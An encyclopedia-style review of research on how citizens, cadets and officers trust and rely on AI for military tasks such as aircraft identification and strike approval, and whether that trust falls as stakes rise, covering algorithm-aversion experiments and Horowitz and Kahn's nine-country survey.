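# Public and Expert Trust in AI for Military and International Security Tasks, and How It Varies with Stakes

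## What trust, reliance and stakes mean, and how they are measured

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort satellite images, plan supply, propose targets and, in some weapons, to open fire. Research on trust in military AI examines how far citizens, soldiers, officers and engineers will depend on such systems, and whether they depend on them less when a mistake would do more harm. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) describes one body of research in which people rely too heavily on machines and another in which people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise. *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (Shereshevsky, 2026) criticizes legal and ethical writing on air strikes for mostly assuming over-reliance and overlooking the wariness. The findings conflict partly because people do behave differently, and partly because researchers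 use the same words for different measurements.

Suppose a warship's radar picks up an approaching aircraft, and software labels it hostile based on its position, speed, electronic emissions and failure to answer the coded query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The air defence operator cannot see the aircraft, which may be a fighter about to launch a missile or an airliner with a faulty transponder, and has perhaps a minute to decide whether to fire or wait.

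Software of this kind is a decision-support system, which analyses data and recommends an action that a human accepts or rejects. There is a human in the loop because no missile leaves the ship until the operator approves. Crews can change that arrangement by switching modes. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) describes the modes of two American air defence systems, the Navy's Aegis and the Army's Patriot. Crews using both systems have killed people by mistake, with Aegis in 1988 and with Patriot in 2003. In the most manual mode, a person identifies every radar track. In a middle mode, the computer picks out the threats and a person engages them. In the most automatic mode, the computer fires on whatever meets preset criteria unless a person stops it. The system is then an autonomous weapon, which selects and attacks targets without a human approving each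 attack.

### Trust, confidence, reliance and support

Trust is the operator's willingness to depend on a system whose result the operator cannot fully check. Confidence is an expectation that the system will work, based on testing, rules or track record rather than personal experience of it. Horowitz and Kahn take the distinction between trust and confidence from the sociologist Niklas Luhmann. A sailor on a first watch may have confidence in the software because the navy certified it, while a veteran who has seen it mislabel airliners may distrust it despite the certification. Reliance is behavior, such as whether either sailor acts on the software's output when it marks an aircraft as hostile. Support is approval of a military use of AI, which a citizen can give without trusting the software or ever having to depend on it.

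Not all authors follow these definitions. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) defines trust as the decision to use a technology because one perceives that it will perform reliably, which combines elements of confidence and reliance. *Trust in AI*, from the British defence institute RUSI, defines trust in terms of people's expectations of how the AI will behave and leaves out the machine's morals. *Principles for understanding trust in artificial intelligence* (Everett, Claessens and colleagues, 2026), a psychology review, distinguishes trust in a system's performance from trust in its ethics. It cites a preprint in which performance was the stronger indicator of overall trust for a map application, while morality was the stronger indicator for autonomous killer drones. If that finding holds up, better accuracy figures may increase trust in a weapon less than trust in a navigation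 app. Some philosophers object to speaking of trust in AI at all, because they hold that only a being capable of good will can be an object of trust. Even if they are right, researchers can still study how people answer questions about trusting AI and whether they act on its advice.

A study's method limits what it can find out. Polls record what people say, usually about whether they support something. For example, *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) asked people in nine countries how appropriate they found six military uses of AI. This measures support, and a respondent who finds a use appropriate may still doubt that the system works.

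In a survey experiment, researchers randomly give respondents different versions of a scenario, so that differences in the answers show the effect of whatever they changed. A conjoint experiment varies several features at once and estimates the effect of each. In *Exploring the artificial intelligence "Trust paradox"*, Kreps, George and colleagues (2023) showed 1,008 Americans scenarios that combined five fields of use, including armed drones, with three degrees of autonomy, three levels of precision and three kinds of regulator. After each scenario, they asked separately whether the respondent supported the use and whether the respondent trusted it. On a scale from 0 to 1, support was about 0.05 higher than trust, and 0.054 higher for armed drones. The gap was small but appeared in every field, so using support as a measure of trust will slightly overstate trust. In *The political viability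 of AI on the battlefield*, Zwald, Kennedy and Ozer (2025) separately measured support for using force, trust in the system's reliability, a more personal kind of trust in it, and the blame that people put on drone operators when a mistake kills civilians.

Researchers measure reliance with a behavioural task, not with these answers. In the task, a person makes a judgement, receives advice and judges again. The switching rate is the share of decisions that people change after receiving advice. A person whose first answer already matched the advice has no reason to change it, so a switching rate of 20 percent does not mean that people ignored the advice the other 80 percent of the time.

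People can rely on an AI system more or less than their stated trust suggests. Everett and colleagues report studies in which people said they trusted an AI system but did not use it. They also report a cross-cultural study in which people said they trusted AI moral advisers less than human ones, but revised their judgements by similar amounts after hearing from either. A poll in which officers express distrust is therefore weak evidence that they would overrule the software on watch. Behavioural tasks are limited too, because the stakes are only described on a screen and no one dies if a respondent gets it wrong.

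### Scoring a decision

Automation bias means relying on an automated system more than its accuracy warrants. Algorithm aversion means rejecting an algorithm's advice despite evidence that it is at least as good as the alternative. To count them, a researcher has to know two things about each decision, whether the advice was right and whether the person followed it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, who gave an aircraft identification task to cadets at the United States Military Academy at West Point and compared them with members of the public, scored the answers in this way:

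| | Person follows the advice | Person rejects the advice |
|---|---|---|
| **Advice is right** | Correct use | Algorithm aversion |
| **Advice is wrong** | Automation bias | Correct rejection |

In the warship example, the lower left cell covers an operator who fires on an airliner because the software wrongly classified it as hostile, and the upper right cell covers an operator who dismisses a correct warning and loses the ship.

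The lower left cell holds errors of commission, in which a person acts on wrong advice. Automation bias also produces errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the system raised no alarm. For example, the software misses an incoming fighter, and an operator who has grown used to its warnings does not look. The table excludes omissions because there was no advice to follow or reject. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin could not measure them because participants who received no advice could not revise their answer. An experiment can therefore find little automation bias but miss the kind that comes from inattention.

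The table scores single decisions, whereas the definitions concern how much a person relies on a system over many decisions. Suppose the software is right about 95 aircraft in 100 and the operator, working alone, about 80. An operator who always follows the software makes 5 errors instead of 20, and all 5 count as automation bias. Calling that bias is fair only if the operator could have told those 5 cases from the rest, so Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin restricted the scoring to rounds in which participants could check the aircraft against a printed guide, and to cases where the AI had contradicted their first answer. The aversion cell is less precise, because a person who sticks with a first answer against correct advice may distrust the algorithm or may simply feel sure of what they saw. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin acknowledge that their design cannot separate the two. Ideally, an operator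 would have calibrated trust, which matches how reliable the system is on the task at hand. Such an operator would still make some errors of both kinds.

The rate of automation bias also depends on which decisions the researcher counts. If people receive 100 correct and 100 incorrect recommendations and follow 20 of the incorrect ones, the rate is 10 percent of all decisions but 20 percent of the decisions where the advice was wrong.

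Another way to detect aversion is to change the source of the advice. In *Black Box Warfare* (2026), an experiment by Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross, participants decided whether to approve strikes based on information from either human intelligence officers or a replica of a military decision-support system. Aversion there means approving fewer strikes when the machine is the source, which shows a preference between advisers but does not by itself show which approvals were mistakes. In the two-by-two table, by contrast, a person who ignores good advice from both humans and machines counts as averse to algorithms. Two studies that report "algorithm aversion" can therefore have found quite different things.

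### What researchers have called stakes

Stakes are how bad the result of a wrong decision would be. The operator faces high stakes whether they fire or wait, since firing wrongly may kill a planeload of passengers and waiting wrongly may sink the ship. High stakes alone are therefore not a reason to reject the software, because they increase the harm from rejecting good advice as well as from following bad advice.

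Researchers have used "stakes" to mean several different things. One is lethality, meaning whether the system takes a direct part in killing. Jungherr and colleagues built their six uses around lethality, but a non-lethal use can still have high stakes. Their grid classifies software that recommends evacuation routes during combat as non-lethal, though a wrong route could kill everyone who takes it.

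Stakes can also be measured by the number of civilians at risk. Shereshevsky compares strikes that differ in collateral damage, meaning harm to civilians and their property around a target. Heavy collateral damage makes a strike worse even when the target is correctly identified, which complicates the measure. Comparing human and machine sources for the same strike avoids this problem because the harm is then equal. In his conjoint experiment, Lushenko instead treats civilian deaths as a sign of how effective an AI system was. Officers read how many civilians had died when an imaginary system went into use. If they trusted a system less after reading of more deaths, they may have been reacting to poor performance rather than to higher stakes.

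Stakes can also mean the level of the decision. At the tactical level a crew or a company fights an engagement, and at the strategic level leaders debate whether to use force abroad. Lushenko describes his study as one of strategic decisions, but every officer in it read about the same large war against a peer adversary, so his results cannot show whether trust changes between the levels. Nuclear use has the highest stakes on any such scale, because a single error could start a war that kills millions.

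However stakes are defined, three other things tend to change with them: difficulty (how hard it is to get the answer right unaided), time pressure (how long a person has) and autonomy (how much the system does without human approval). Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita list difficulty, time limits, workload and stress as features of a task that can worsen automation bias or, in some cases, reduce it. A warship crew under attack faces all four along with high stakes, and it is hard to tell from an accident report which of these factors influenced the crew.

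Experiments can separate the effects of stakes from those of difficulty and time pressure, but they often vary something other than the stakes. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft task, participants had 10 or 7 seconds to identify an aircraft with features partly or wholly hidden, while the imagined consequences of an error stayed the same. Greater reliance in the harder rounds would therefore be an effect of difficulty and time pressure. The distinction matters because high stakes may make a person want to double-check a lethal recommendation, while time pressure leaves less chance to do so. Surveys have a similar problem with autonomy. People who object to a weapon that kills without human approval may object to the killing, the missing approval or the combination of the two. To tell which, a survey needs to include questions about lethal systems under human control.

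### The range of uses, and who counts as public or expert

Most military AI is used for tasks other than firing weapons. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* lists logistics, recruitment, intelligence and targeting as tasks with different levels of risk. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin add predicting equipment failures, disaster relief, ranking patients for medical care and drafting courses of action for a commander. Image analysis, such as using software to identify supply routes in satellite pictures, is close to combat but not part of it.

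Using AI to recommend targets is a step closer to the use of force. Israel has done this in Gaza with the systems Gospel and Lavender, and the United States has used its Maven Smart System to speed up targeting in the war against Iran. Autonomous weapons are at the far end of the range. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, notes that states have fielded systems with autonomous functions for decades, including the Phalanx gun, which defends ships at close range, and Harpy-class loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find something to attack. A respondent who hears only "military AI" could be thinking of any of these uses.

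"The public" usually means a sample of adults chosen to resemble a national population. Horowitz and Kahn surveyed about 9,000 people in nine countries, and so did Jungherr and colleagues, but only four countries were in both surveys (the United States, China, France and the United Kingdom). Horowitz and Kahn sampled only city dwellers in China and Russia. Neither survey included Ukraine or Israel, where people have seen military AI in use at close range.

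"Expert" covers people with little in common. The officers in Lushenko's sample attended the US Army and Naval War Colleges, were mostly between 36 and 55, and belong to the group that will supply the services' generals and admirals. The West Point cadets averaged under 23 and had not yet been commissioned. Software engineers may know how military AI systems fail without ever having served in a crew that uses one, while many officers have served in such a crew but don't know how the systems fail.

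Whether the public can stand in for any of these people depends on the task. Horowitz and Kahn argue that it can for identifying aircraft, because fairly junior personnel do that job and there is no reason to expect them to judge differently from anyone else. Their later comparison with cadets tested that assumption. The same argument is harder to make for approving a strike or advising a president in a crisis, where training, law and personal responsibility for the outcome all affect the choice.

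## Civilian experiments on whether people reject algorithms more when more is at risk

The claim that people grow warier of algorithms as the stakes rise comes from civilian research, mostly on forecasting and consumer choices. Before this research began, the psychologist Paul Meehl argued in a 1954 book that statistical formulas predict better than human experts, and the experts were sceptical. As Logg, Minson and Moore recount in *Algorithm appreciation* (2019), decades passed before researchers tested this distrust, and the results did not always confirm it. Most of the best-known experiments varied something other than stakes, such as whether participants had seen the algorithm make a mistake or what kind of task it performed.

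### Reactions to an algorithm before and after it errs

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) gave the effect its name. Participants made forecasts. In one study, they ranked American states by the number of departing airline passengers. Participants first saw how a statistical model had performed, how a human had performed, both, or, in the control group, neither. They then chose whether their pay would depend on the model's future forecasts or a human's. Those who had seen the model perform had less confidence in it and chose it less often, even if they had seen it beat the human. Dietvorst and colleagues concluded that people lose confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person who makes the same mistake.

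In the experiment's control groups, as Logg and colleagues point out, participants did not avoid the model and often preferred it, yet later papers have cited the experiment as evidence that people distrust algorithms in general. The experiment compared people who had seen the model make errors with people who had not, so it cannot show how people respond when errors have worse consequences. It is still relevant to warship crews, who see their software make mistakes in exercises and may stop using it while it is still more accurate than they are.

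Logg and colleagues studied people who had not seen the algorithm fail and found a preference for algorithms, which they call algorithm appreciation. In their first experiment, 202 people guessed a person's weight from a photograph, received advice of 163 pounds (the true weight was 164) and guessed again. Some read that the advice came from an algorithm and others that it came from other people. The researchers measured "weight on advice", the share of the distance between the first guess and the advice that a person moves when guessing again. Someone who guesses 143, receives advice of 163 and settles on 152 has moved 9 of the 20 pounds, which gives a weight on advice of 0.45. The average was 0.45 when the advice was attributed to an algorithm and 0.30 when it was attributed to people. Forecasts of song rankings and of romantic attraction showed similar gaps. Logg and colleagues also asked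 119 academic researchers to predict the result for romantic attraction, and on average they expected aversion to the algorithm.

When participants chose whose estimate would determine their bonus, 88 percent preferred the algorithm to another participant, but only 66 percent preferred it to themselves. Another experiment compared forecasts by 301 members of the public and 70 professionals who worked in American national security. The questions included whether the European Union or a North American country would impose sanctions over a cyberattack. The professionals gave little weight to advice from any source, and when the advice came from an algorithm, their forecasts were less accurate than the public's. Since they discounted human advice as well, overconfidence explains their behavior better than a dislike of machines. The prizes in these experiments were small, such as a raffle ticket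 for $10 or an iPad, so the results do not rule out that people reject algorithms when an error could be disastrous.

### The kind of task

Castelo, Bos and Lehmann (2019) write in *Let the Machine Decide*, a summary of six experiments with over 56,000 participants, that consumers seem less willing to rely on algorithms when the stakes are higher. But they were mainly interested in whether a task seems objective (based on measurable facts) or subjective (based on opinion and intuition). In one experiment, they ran online advertisements for financial and dating advice from either a human or an algorithm. For financial advice, 1.8 percent of viewers clicked on the advertisement for the human and 1.6 percent on the one for the algorithm. For dating advice, the figures were 2.1 and 0.5 percent. People risk more with bad financial advice, which can cost them their savings, than with a bad match,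 which may waste an evening, so high stakes do not explain why they avoided the algorithm for dating.

In another experiment, participants could rely on an algorithm to predict a stock index. Some read that share prices depend on numerical indicators, and others read that they depend on feelings and intuition. Reliance averaged 0.41 in the first group and 0.22 in the second, although the task and the consequences of an error were the same. The difference nearly disappeared (0.40 against 0.36) among participants who had read that algorithms can make art and music and understand emotions. A similar effect could appear in military work, where identifying an aircraft seems objective and deciding whether a strike would harm too many civilians seems a matter of judgement. If people reject software more often for the strike decision, they may be reacting to the kind of decision rather than the number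 of lives at risk.

Survey comparisons between domains have the same problem. *Trust in artificial intelligence* (Orbán and Stefkovics, 2025) presented 2,100 people in Hungary with hypothetical decisions about medical diagnosis, hiring, transport and financial investment. One group read about decisions with human involvement and the other about decisions that relied on automated AI. Respondents found the human version more trustworthy in every domain except investment. People who understood AI well, had few privacy concerns or had an open personality reacted less negatively to the AI version. The investment exception fits the advertising result, but a bad investment can ruin a household, while a bad hiring decision may only delay someone's career. The four domains cannot be ranked by stakes, and they differ in how familiar and how objective the decisions seem.

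### Decisions with trivial and serious consequences

Filiz, Judek and colleagues (2023), in *The extent of algorithm aversion in decision-making situations with varying gravity*, tested whether people reject algorithms more often when the consequences are more serious. Each of 143 students at a German university played a businessperson who had to assign a service either to an algorithm that succeeded 70 percent of the time or to human experts who succeeded 60 percent of the time. Three of the six services could do serious harm if they went wrong: driving, reading MRI scans and assessing criminal case files. The other three were matchmaking, choosing recipes and forecasting the weather. A student received €4 if the service succeeded, so choosing the humans cost 40 cents on average. For the serious services, 49.3 percent of students chose the humans, compared with 29.2 percent for the trivial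 ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014).

A gap of 20 percentage points is large, but the services differ in more than their consequences. A student might dislike the thought of a driverless car, or think that a criminal case deserves a human reader, without weighing the risk. The students' own ratings also fit the division only loosely. On a 0-to-10 scale of gravity, they gave recipes 7.9 and criminal case files 8.7. They rated MRI scans highest, at 9.4, yet fewer of them rejected the algorithm for scans (46 percent) than for case files (55 percent). With 22 to 25 students per service, such differences could easily be chance. Only a quarter of students rejected the algorithm for matchmaking, while the algorithmic dating advertisement drew about a quarter as many clicks as the human one. Filiz and colleagues gave their students figures showing that the algorithm was better,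 and the advertisements gave none, so evidence of accuracy may overcome much of people's reluctance to use algorithms for subjective tasks.

Filiz, Kirchhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithm aversion depending on the consequences of a decision*, acknowledged that the earlier design could not isolate the effect of consequences, and ran a new experiment that varied only the consequences. They asked 150 students to choose between a management consultant who was right in 60 percent of cases and a computer program that was right in 70 percent, for a complex business decision. Half read that success or failure would barely affect the company's profits. The other half read that success would raise profits significantly and that failure could destroy the company. In the first group, 17.3 percent chose the consultant, compared with 30.7 percent in the second.

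The result points in the same direction as the 2023 experiment but is weak. Its p-value of 0.056 is above the usual 0.05 threshold, and with 75 students in each group, the data are compatible with a difference anywhere from almost zero to about 27 percentage points. The share choosing the consultant rose from 11.5 to 36.2 percent among the 99 business students, who account for the whole effect. Among the other 51 students, it fell from 7 out of 23 to 6 out of 28. These numbers are too small to show that non-business students respond differently, but they are a reason to wait for a replication. The stakes also differed only in the story the students read, since all of them received €1 for a successful decision in either version.

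Filiz and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment by Renier, Schmid Mast and Bekbergenova that varied how badly an algorithm's error would affect someone, such as a person wrongly refused a job or a loan. It found no effect of more serious consequences on aversion to the algorithm. Participants had no evidence that the algorithm was the better option and were not paid for choosing well, which could explain the different result. The direct civilian evidence on whether higher stakes alone increase aversion therefore consists mainly of one borderline result and one null result.

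### Moral conviction and severe errors

High-stakes decisions tend to be morally charged too. Dietvorst and Bartels (2022) measured stakes and moral relevance separately in *Consumers Object to Algorithms Making Morally Relevant Tradeoffs*. About 400 participants considered six decisions about allocating something between two groups of people, ranging from shop coupons to helicopter rescue during a flood. For each, they said whether they would prefer a person or an equally accurate algorithm to decide. They also rated how high the stakes were, how important the decision was and how serious a wrong choice would be, and the researchers averaged these ratings into one score. The researchers used a separate score for how much the decision involved participants' beliefs about right and wrong.

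People with stronger moral convictions about a decision preferred the human more strongly. The combined score for stakes and importance was a much weaker predictor (p = 0.06), and it had no detectable effect once the researchers controlled for the type of decision (p = 0.84). Dietvorst and Bartels measured these attitudes but did not manipulate them, so the analysis cannot prove that moral conviction causes the preference. It does suggest that moral concern explains some of the apparent effect of stakes in other studies.

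Another of their experiments, with 1,605 participants, examined what people object to when an algorithm makes decisions. In the scenario, a health insurer needed a new way to decide which prescription medicines to cover, and participants rated how likely they would be to switch insurers on a scale from 1 to 5. The average was 2.10 if a new employee made the decisions and 2.91 if an algorithm did. Training the employee to decide only by weighing measurable costs and benefits raised the employee's average to 2.66, about two-thirds of the way to the algorithm's. The same instruction raised the algorithm's average only slightly, to 3.08, probably because people assume that algorithms already work that way. So people object partly to the method of deciding, and they may also object to a human who uses it. An officer who applied a fixed formula to civilian deaths might meet some of the same resistance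 as software.

*How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification* (Freel, Pias and colleagues, 2025) varied the severity of an error that an AI system had already made. The 364 participants played either military operators looking for security risks or social media moderators protecting children, and each saw the system classify 14 images. In most groups the system made one error, always a false alarm, which an earlier panel had judged severe or mild. Trust on a five-point scale averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. It was lowest, at 2.72, when a severe error came on the last image.

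The military setting did not significantly lower trust overall, although the drop in trust after a severe final error was clear only in that setting. Each of the 16 groups had about 23 people, too few for a firm conclusion about combinations of setting, severity and timing. Freel and colleagues measured stated trust and offered no human alternative, so their result is not evidence of algorithm aversion in the strict sense. Some loss of trust after a severe error is also reasonable, because a system that makes worse mistakes is less safe than another with the same accuracy. It is harder to justify trusting a system less just because its only error came last.

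### Whether higher stakes justify less deference

Suppose the software on a warship identifies 90 percent of aircraft correctly, and the operator, working alone, identifies 80 percent. The ship must follow one judgement or the other, and every error causes the same loss, L. The average loss per decision is then 0.1L with the software and 0.2L with the operator. If L is 10 lives, the averages are 1 and 2 lives, and if L is 300 lives, they are 30 and 60. The software is the better choice at any value of L, and its advantage of 0.1L grows with the stakes.

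Even someone who dislikes risk does better with the software, because the only possible outcomes are a correct decision or a loss of L, and the software is more likely to decide correctly. The same reasoning applies to the students in the two German experiments, who lowered their chance of payment by choosing the human. Filiz and colleagues call the pattern a "tragedy" because people reject the more reliable option most often when success matters most.

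Higher stakes do justify more checking. If a second sensor or a radio call would catch half of the software's errors, it would reduce the average loss from 0.1L to 0.05L, so it would be worth doing whenever the time and effort it took were worth less than 0.05L. A crew with time to spare should therefore go to much more trouble to verify a recommendation to fire than a shop would to verify a film recommendation. An operator who pauses to verify correct advice is not necessarily averse to algorithms, but an experiment that only lets people accept or reject advice could not distinguish checking from aversion.

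Sunstein and Gaffe (2024), in *An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion*, point out that when nobody knows whether the algorithm or the human is better, preferring the human is not necessarily a mistake. The warship example assumes that the accuracy figures are known, that all errors are equally bad and that only errors matter. In military decisions, at least one of these assumptions is often false.

**Unequal costs of errors.** Let F be the cost of a false alarm, such as firing on an airliner, and M the cost of a miss, such as letting a fighter through. Suppose the errors over 100 aircraft are as follows:

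| | Correct | False alarms | Misses | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Software** | 90 | 9 | 1 | 9F + M |
| **Operator** | 80 | 4 | 16 | 4F + 16M |

The operator is the better choice if 5F is greater than 15M, meaning that a false alarm is more than three times as bad as a miss. Doubling the harm from both errors doesn't change which choice is better. Higher stakes matter here only if they make one kind of error worse relative to the other, as when a ship moves from open ocean to a busy civilian air route. That move also changes the numbers of airliners and fighters, which changes the proportion of false alarms to misses.

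The software's 90 percent accuracy figure may come from tests that do not resemble the battle. Suppose its accuracy falls to 60 percent in conditions it was not built for, while the operator's stays at 80 percent. The crew should then prefer the software only if they are more than two-thirds sure that the test conditions apply, since two-thirds of 90 plus one-third of 60 is 80. The size of the loss again does not affect the choice. But high stakes often signal this problem, because wars are rare and an enemy has good reason to create situations that the designers did not foresee. The operator may also do worse in those situations, so the choice depends on whose accuracy falls further.

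**Rare catastrophic errors.** Average accuracy can hide a small chance of a catastrophic error. Suppose one in every hundred of the software's errors is catastrophic, which is one in every thousand of its decisions, and the operator never makes a catastrophic error. The operator becomes the better choice once a catastrophe is more than about 100 times as harmful as an ordinary error. It is hard to test whether the risk is that high, because showing with 95 percent confidence that catastrophes occur in fewer than one decision in a thousand would take about 3,000 trials without one. This is probably the strongest argument for caution at very high stakes, although it applies equally to people, who also make rare and terrible mistakes.

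**Accountability.** Some participants in the image classification experiment objected that AI cannot bear legal or moral responsibility for harm. An armed force may need someone who can explain a decision and whom a court or commander can punish if it was reckless. That is a reason to have a person approve a strike, but not in itself a reason for that person to overrule good advice. If accountability requires a less accurate decision-maker, it leads to ten extra errors in every hundred decisions in the warship example, and each of those errors does more harm as the stakes rise. Someone who wants people to defer less to AI at higher stakes for the sake of accountability must therefore believe that the value of accountability rises at least as fast as that harm.

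**Moral objection to delegation.** A person may believe that a machine should not decide who dies, even if it would make fewer mistakes than a human. Evidence that the machine is more accurate does not refute this view, which is not about accuracy. In the allocation experiment, the human and the algorithm were equally accurate, so choosing the human added no errors. When the algorithm is more accurate, choosing the human means accepting more errors, and people who object to delegation have to say how many they would accept. The objection is also weaker for decision-support systems, which leave the final choice to a human, than for autonomous weapons.

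Other reasons for rejecting an algorithm do not become stronger when more is at risk. One is an untested belief in one's own judgement, which the national security professionals showed when they ignored useful advice. Another is the impression that a task calls for intuition, if the record shows that the software performs it better. A single memorable failure justifies rejecting the software only if it reveals something new, such as a fault that will recur or a kind of error that the tests missed. If a crew already knew that the software would misidentify one aircraft in ten, the crew learns little from one such error, and would make more errors by switching to an operator who misidentifies two in ten.

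## The aircraft identification experiment with the public and with West Point cadets

Most of the civilian experiments asked people to choose between a human and an algorithm. A radar operator instead receives advice about one particular aircraft and may already have a view of it. Horowitz and Kahn recreated that situation in a 2022 survey experiment with 9,016 adults, about 1,000 in each of nine countries (Australia, China, France, Japan, Russia, South Korea, Sweden, the United Kingdom and the United States). *International Studies Quarterly* published their article in March 2024.

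### The task

Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. They practised on five pictures with no time limit and found out after each one whether they were right. They then completed ten timed rounds, five easier and then five harder. In the harder rounds, the picture could completely hide one of the three features, so participants could not check their answer against the printed guide.

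In each timed round, participants identified an aircraft, received a "team member's" identification, and then kept or changed their answer. The team member was either an AI algorithm or a human analyst. Participants read either that it had "undergone extensive testing and training" for these conditions or that it was "still undergoing testing". Horowitz and Kahn also randomized whether the advice was correct, making eight kinds of advice. In a ninth condition, participants read that their team could not reach them, and their first answer was final.

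The advice was therefore right about half the time, no better than a coin toss, regardless of the description. Participants could not have known this because they received feedback only in the practice rounds.

People changed their answer in 23 percent of the rounds with advice, but it is hard to say how much of the public's switching was automation bias. Members of the public identified an average of 2.65 of the five practice pictures correctly, only slightly more than the 2.5 expected from pure guessing. Someone who is guessing has good reason to follow an extensively tested algorithm, even if its advice turns out to be wrong.

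### How reliance varied with background in AI

Horowitz and Kahn mainly wanted to know whether people who know more about AI rely on it more or less. They gave each participant a score from 0 to 1 for "AI background". Familiarity with AI, such as having read about it in the news, made up two-fifths of the score. Experience, such as programming or using applications that the person recognized as AI, made up another two-fifths, and two quiz questions made up the last fifth. Only 25 of the 9,016 participants answered both questions correctly. The average score was 0.23.

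They predicted that reliance would rise with background and then fall, and they registered the prediction in advance. To test it, they fitted an equation to the rounds with AI advice. If B is the background score and p is the probability that a person changes their answer, the equation is:

log(p / (1 − p)) = constant + 1.289B − 1.547B²

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of switching. The full equation also includes terms for difficulty, practice score, age, country and other characteristics, which the constant absorbs here. As B increases from zero, the first term raises the odds of switching. The squared term lowers them, slightly at first and then more steeply. The curve peaks at B = 1.289 / (2 × 1.547), or about 0.42. Horowitz and Kahn report a predicted switching rate of 20 percent at the lowest level of background, 25 percent at the peak and 16 percent at the highest level.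 Starting from their 20 percent, the equation gives these values:

| AI background score | Predicted switching rate | Position on the scale |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | Lowest possible score |
| 0.23 | 24% | Average participant |
| 0.42 | 25% | Peak of the curve |
| 0.86 | 19% | About the highest score anyone achieved |
| 1 | 16% | Highest possible score |

Nobody scored 1, so the 16 percent is an extrapolation. The participants with the most background had a predicted rate of 19 percent, almost the same as those with none. The difference between the lowest point and the peak is also modest, about one extra changed answer in every 20 rounds.

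The evidence for the rise is stronger than the evidence for the fall. Three-quarters of participants scored below about 0.31, where the fitted curve is still rising, so a small minority determines its shape beyond the peak. The squared term is about 2.4 times its standard error, which is fairly good evidence that the relationship is not a straight line. But an equation of this form can bend only once, so it cannot show whether the curve really declines among experts or levels off. The location of the peak is also uncertain, because the raw averages, without controls, peak at a score of around 0.2 rather than 0.42.

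Each of the three components of the score produced a similar curve. As familiarity increased, predicted switching rose from 19 to 29 percent and then fell to 22 percent. The corresponding figures were 22, 25 and 16 percent for quiz knowledge, and 20, 25 and 18 percent for experience. The result is therefore less likely to depend on how Horowitz and Kahn weighted the components, although all three curves come from the same people.

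### The Dunning–Kruger explanation

Horowitz and Kahn attribute the curve to a version of the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people with little skill in a subject overestimate their ability. They draw on later work by Carmen Sanchez and David Dunning, who described a "beginner's bubble" in which people become overconfident soon after they start learning. They argue that people who know nothing about AI are wary of it. After a little exposure, people know what AI can do but not how it fails, so they follow its advice too readily. As they learn more, they come to understand its failures and can tell when to check its advice.

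The best evidence for this account comes from people who had scored below 60 percent in practice. Horowitz and Kahn looked at the cases where these people switched from a wrong answer to a right one or the reverse. About half of the switches were improvements among those with the least AI background, as expected by chance, compared with nearly 70 percent among those with the most. People with more background therefore seem to have been better at telling good advice from bad, which calibrated trust requires. Few participants had both a low practice score and a high background score, so the 70 percent figure is probably imprecise.

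The evidence for overconfidence is indirect. A direct test would ask people how well they think they understand AI and compare their answers with what they know. Horowitz and Kahn measured background and switching, and inferred overconfidence from the shape of the curve. Something else could produce the same shape. For example, people who follow AI news may trust AI because they have heard mostly about its successes, without overestimating their own understanding.

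The Dunning–Kruger effect can also lead to the opposite prediction. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) applies it to people's skill at the task rather than their knowledge of AI, and predicts that people who overestimate their own performance will rely on AI less because they see no need for help. For a beginner who overrates both the software and their own eyesight, the effect could either increase or decrease reliance on AI.

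*Lower artificial intelligence literacy predicts greater AI receptivity*, a 2025 study by Stephanie Tully, Chiara Longoni and Gil Appel, reports that people who understand AI least are the most open to using it, because they are more likely to see it as magical. On Horowitz and Kahn's curve, by contrast, such people change their answers less than those with an average background. The two findings may be compatible, because Longoni and her co-authors studied receptivity to AI, while Horowitz and Kahn studied whether people changed their answers after advice. Longoni and her co-authors also found that the pattern depends on whether a task seems to require distinctly human qualities, and matching the shape of a wing to a guide does not seem to.

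It is also unclear whether people at the low end were averse to algorithms. They still changed their answer in about a fifth of rounds. Horowitz and Kahn fitted the curve only to rounds with AI advice, so it does not show whether the same people would have listened more to a human analyst. If they would have responded the same way to both, they were reluctant to take advice in general rather than averse to algorithms.

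### Difficulty, testing, trust and practice

Participants relied on advice more in the harder rounds, where the switching rate was 3.5 percentage points higher for AI advice and 4.1 points higher for human advice. This is reasonable, because a person who cannot see an aircraft's tail has less reason to keep their first answer. The effect may be small because many participants were close to guessing even when they could see everything.

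The description of testing had a smaller effect. Participants switched 1.7 points more often when the AI had undergone extensive testing than when testing was still under way, and the difference was almost the same for human analysts. People followed the well-tested human analyst most often, but they followed the AI more often than the human when both were still in testing. Horowitz and Kahn suggest that people may prefer even an unfinished algorithm to an untrained analyst.

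People's general trust in AI affected how they used the information about testing. Horowitz and Kahn measured this trust with seven statements, such as "Artificial intelligence is exciting" and "I find artificial intelligence sinister". Participants with below-median trust responded little to the description of the AI's testing, while those with above-median trust switched substantially more often when the AI was well tested. Publishing test results may therefore have the least effect on the sceptical operators whom armed forces hope to win over.

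It is less certain whether general trust increases reliance overall. In the plotted averages, the least trusting participants switched least, as Horowitz and Kahn had predicted. But the coefficient on positive sentiment toward AI is negative in all four regressions that also control for AI background or one of its components, and only one of the four coefficients is statistically significant at the 5 percent level. Unless the sentiment scale runs in reverse, the regressions do not support the prediction. *Bias in the Loop*, a civilian experiment in which people reviewed AI suggestions, found a clearer relationship. Participants who favored automation accepted incorrect suggestions more often, while sceptics detected more of the errors. Offering a bonus made no meaningful difference.

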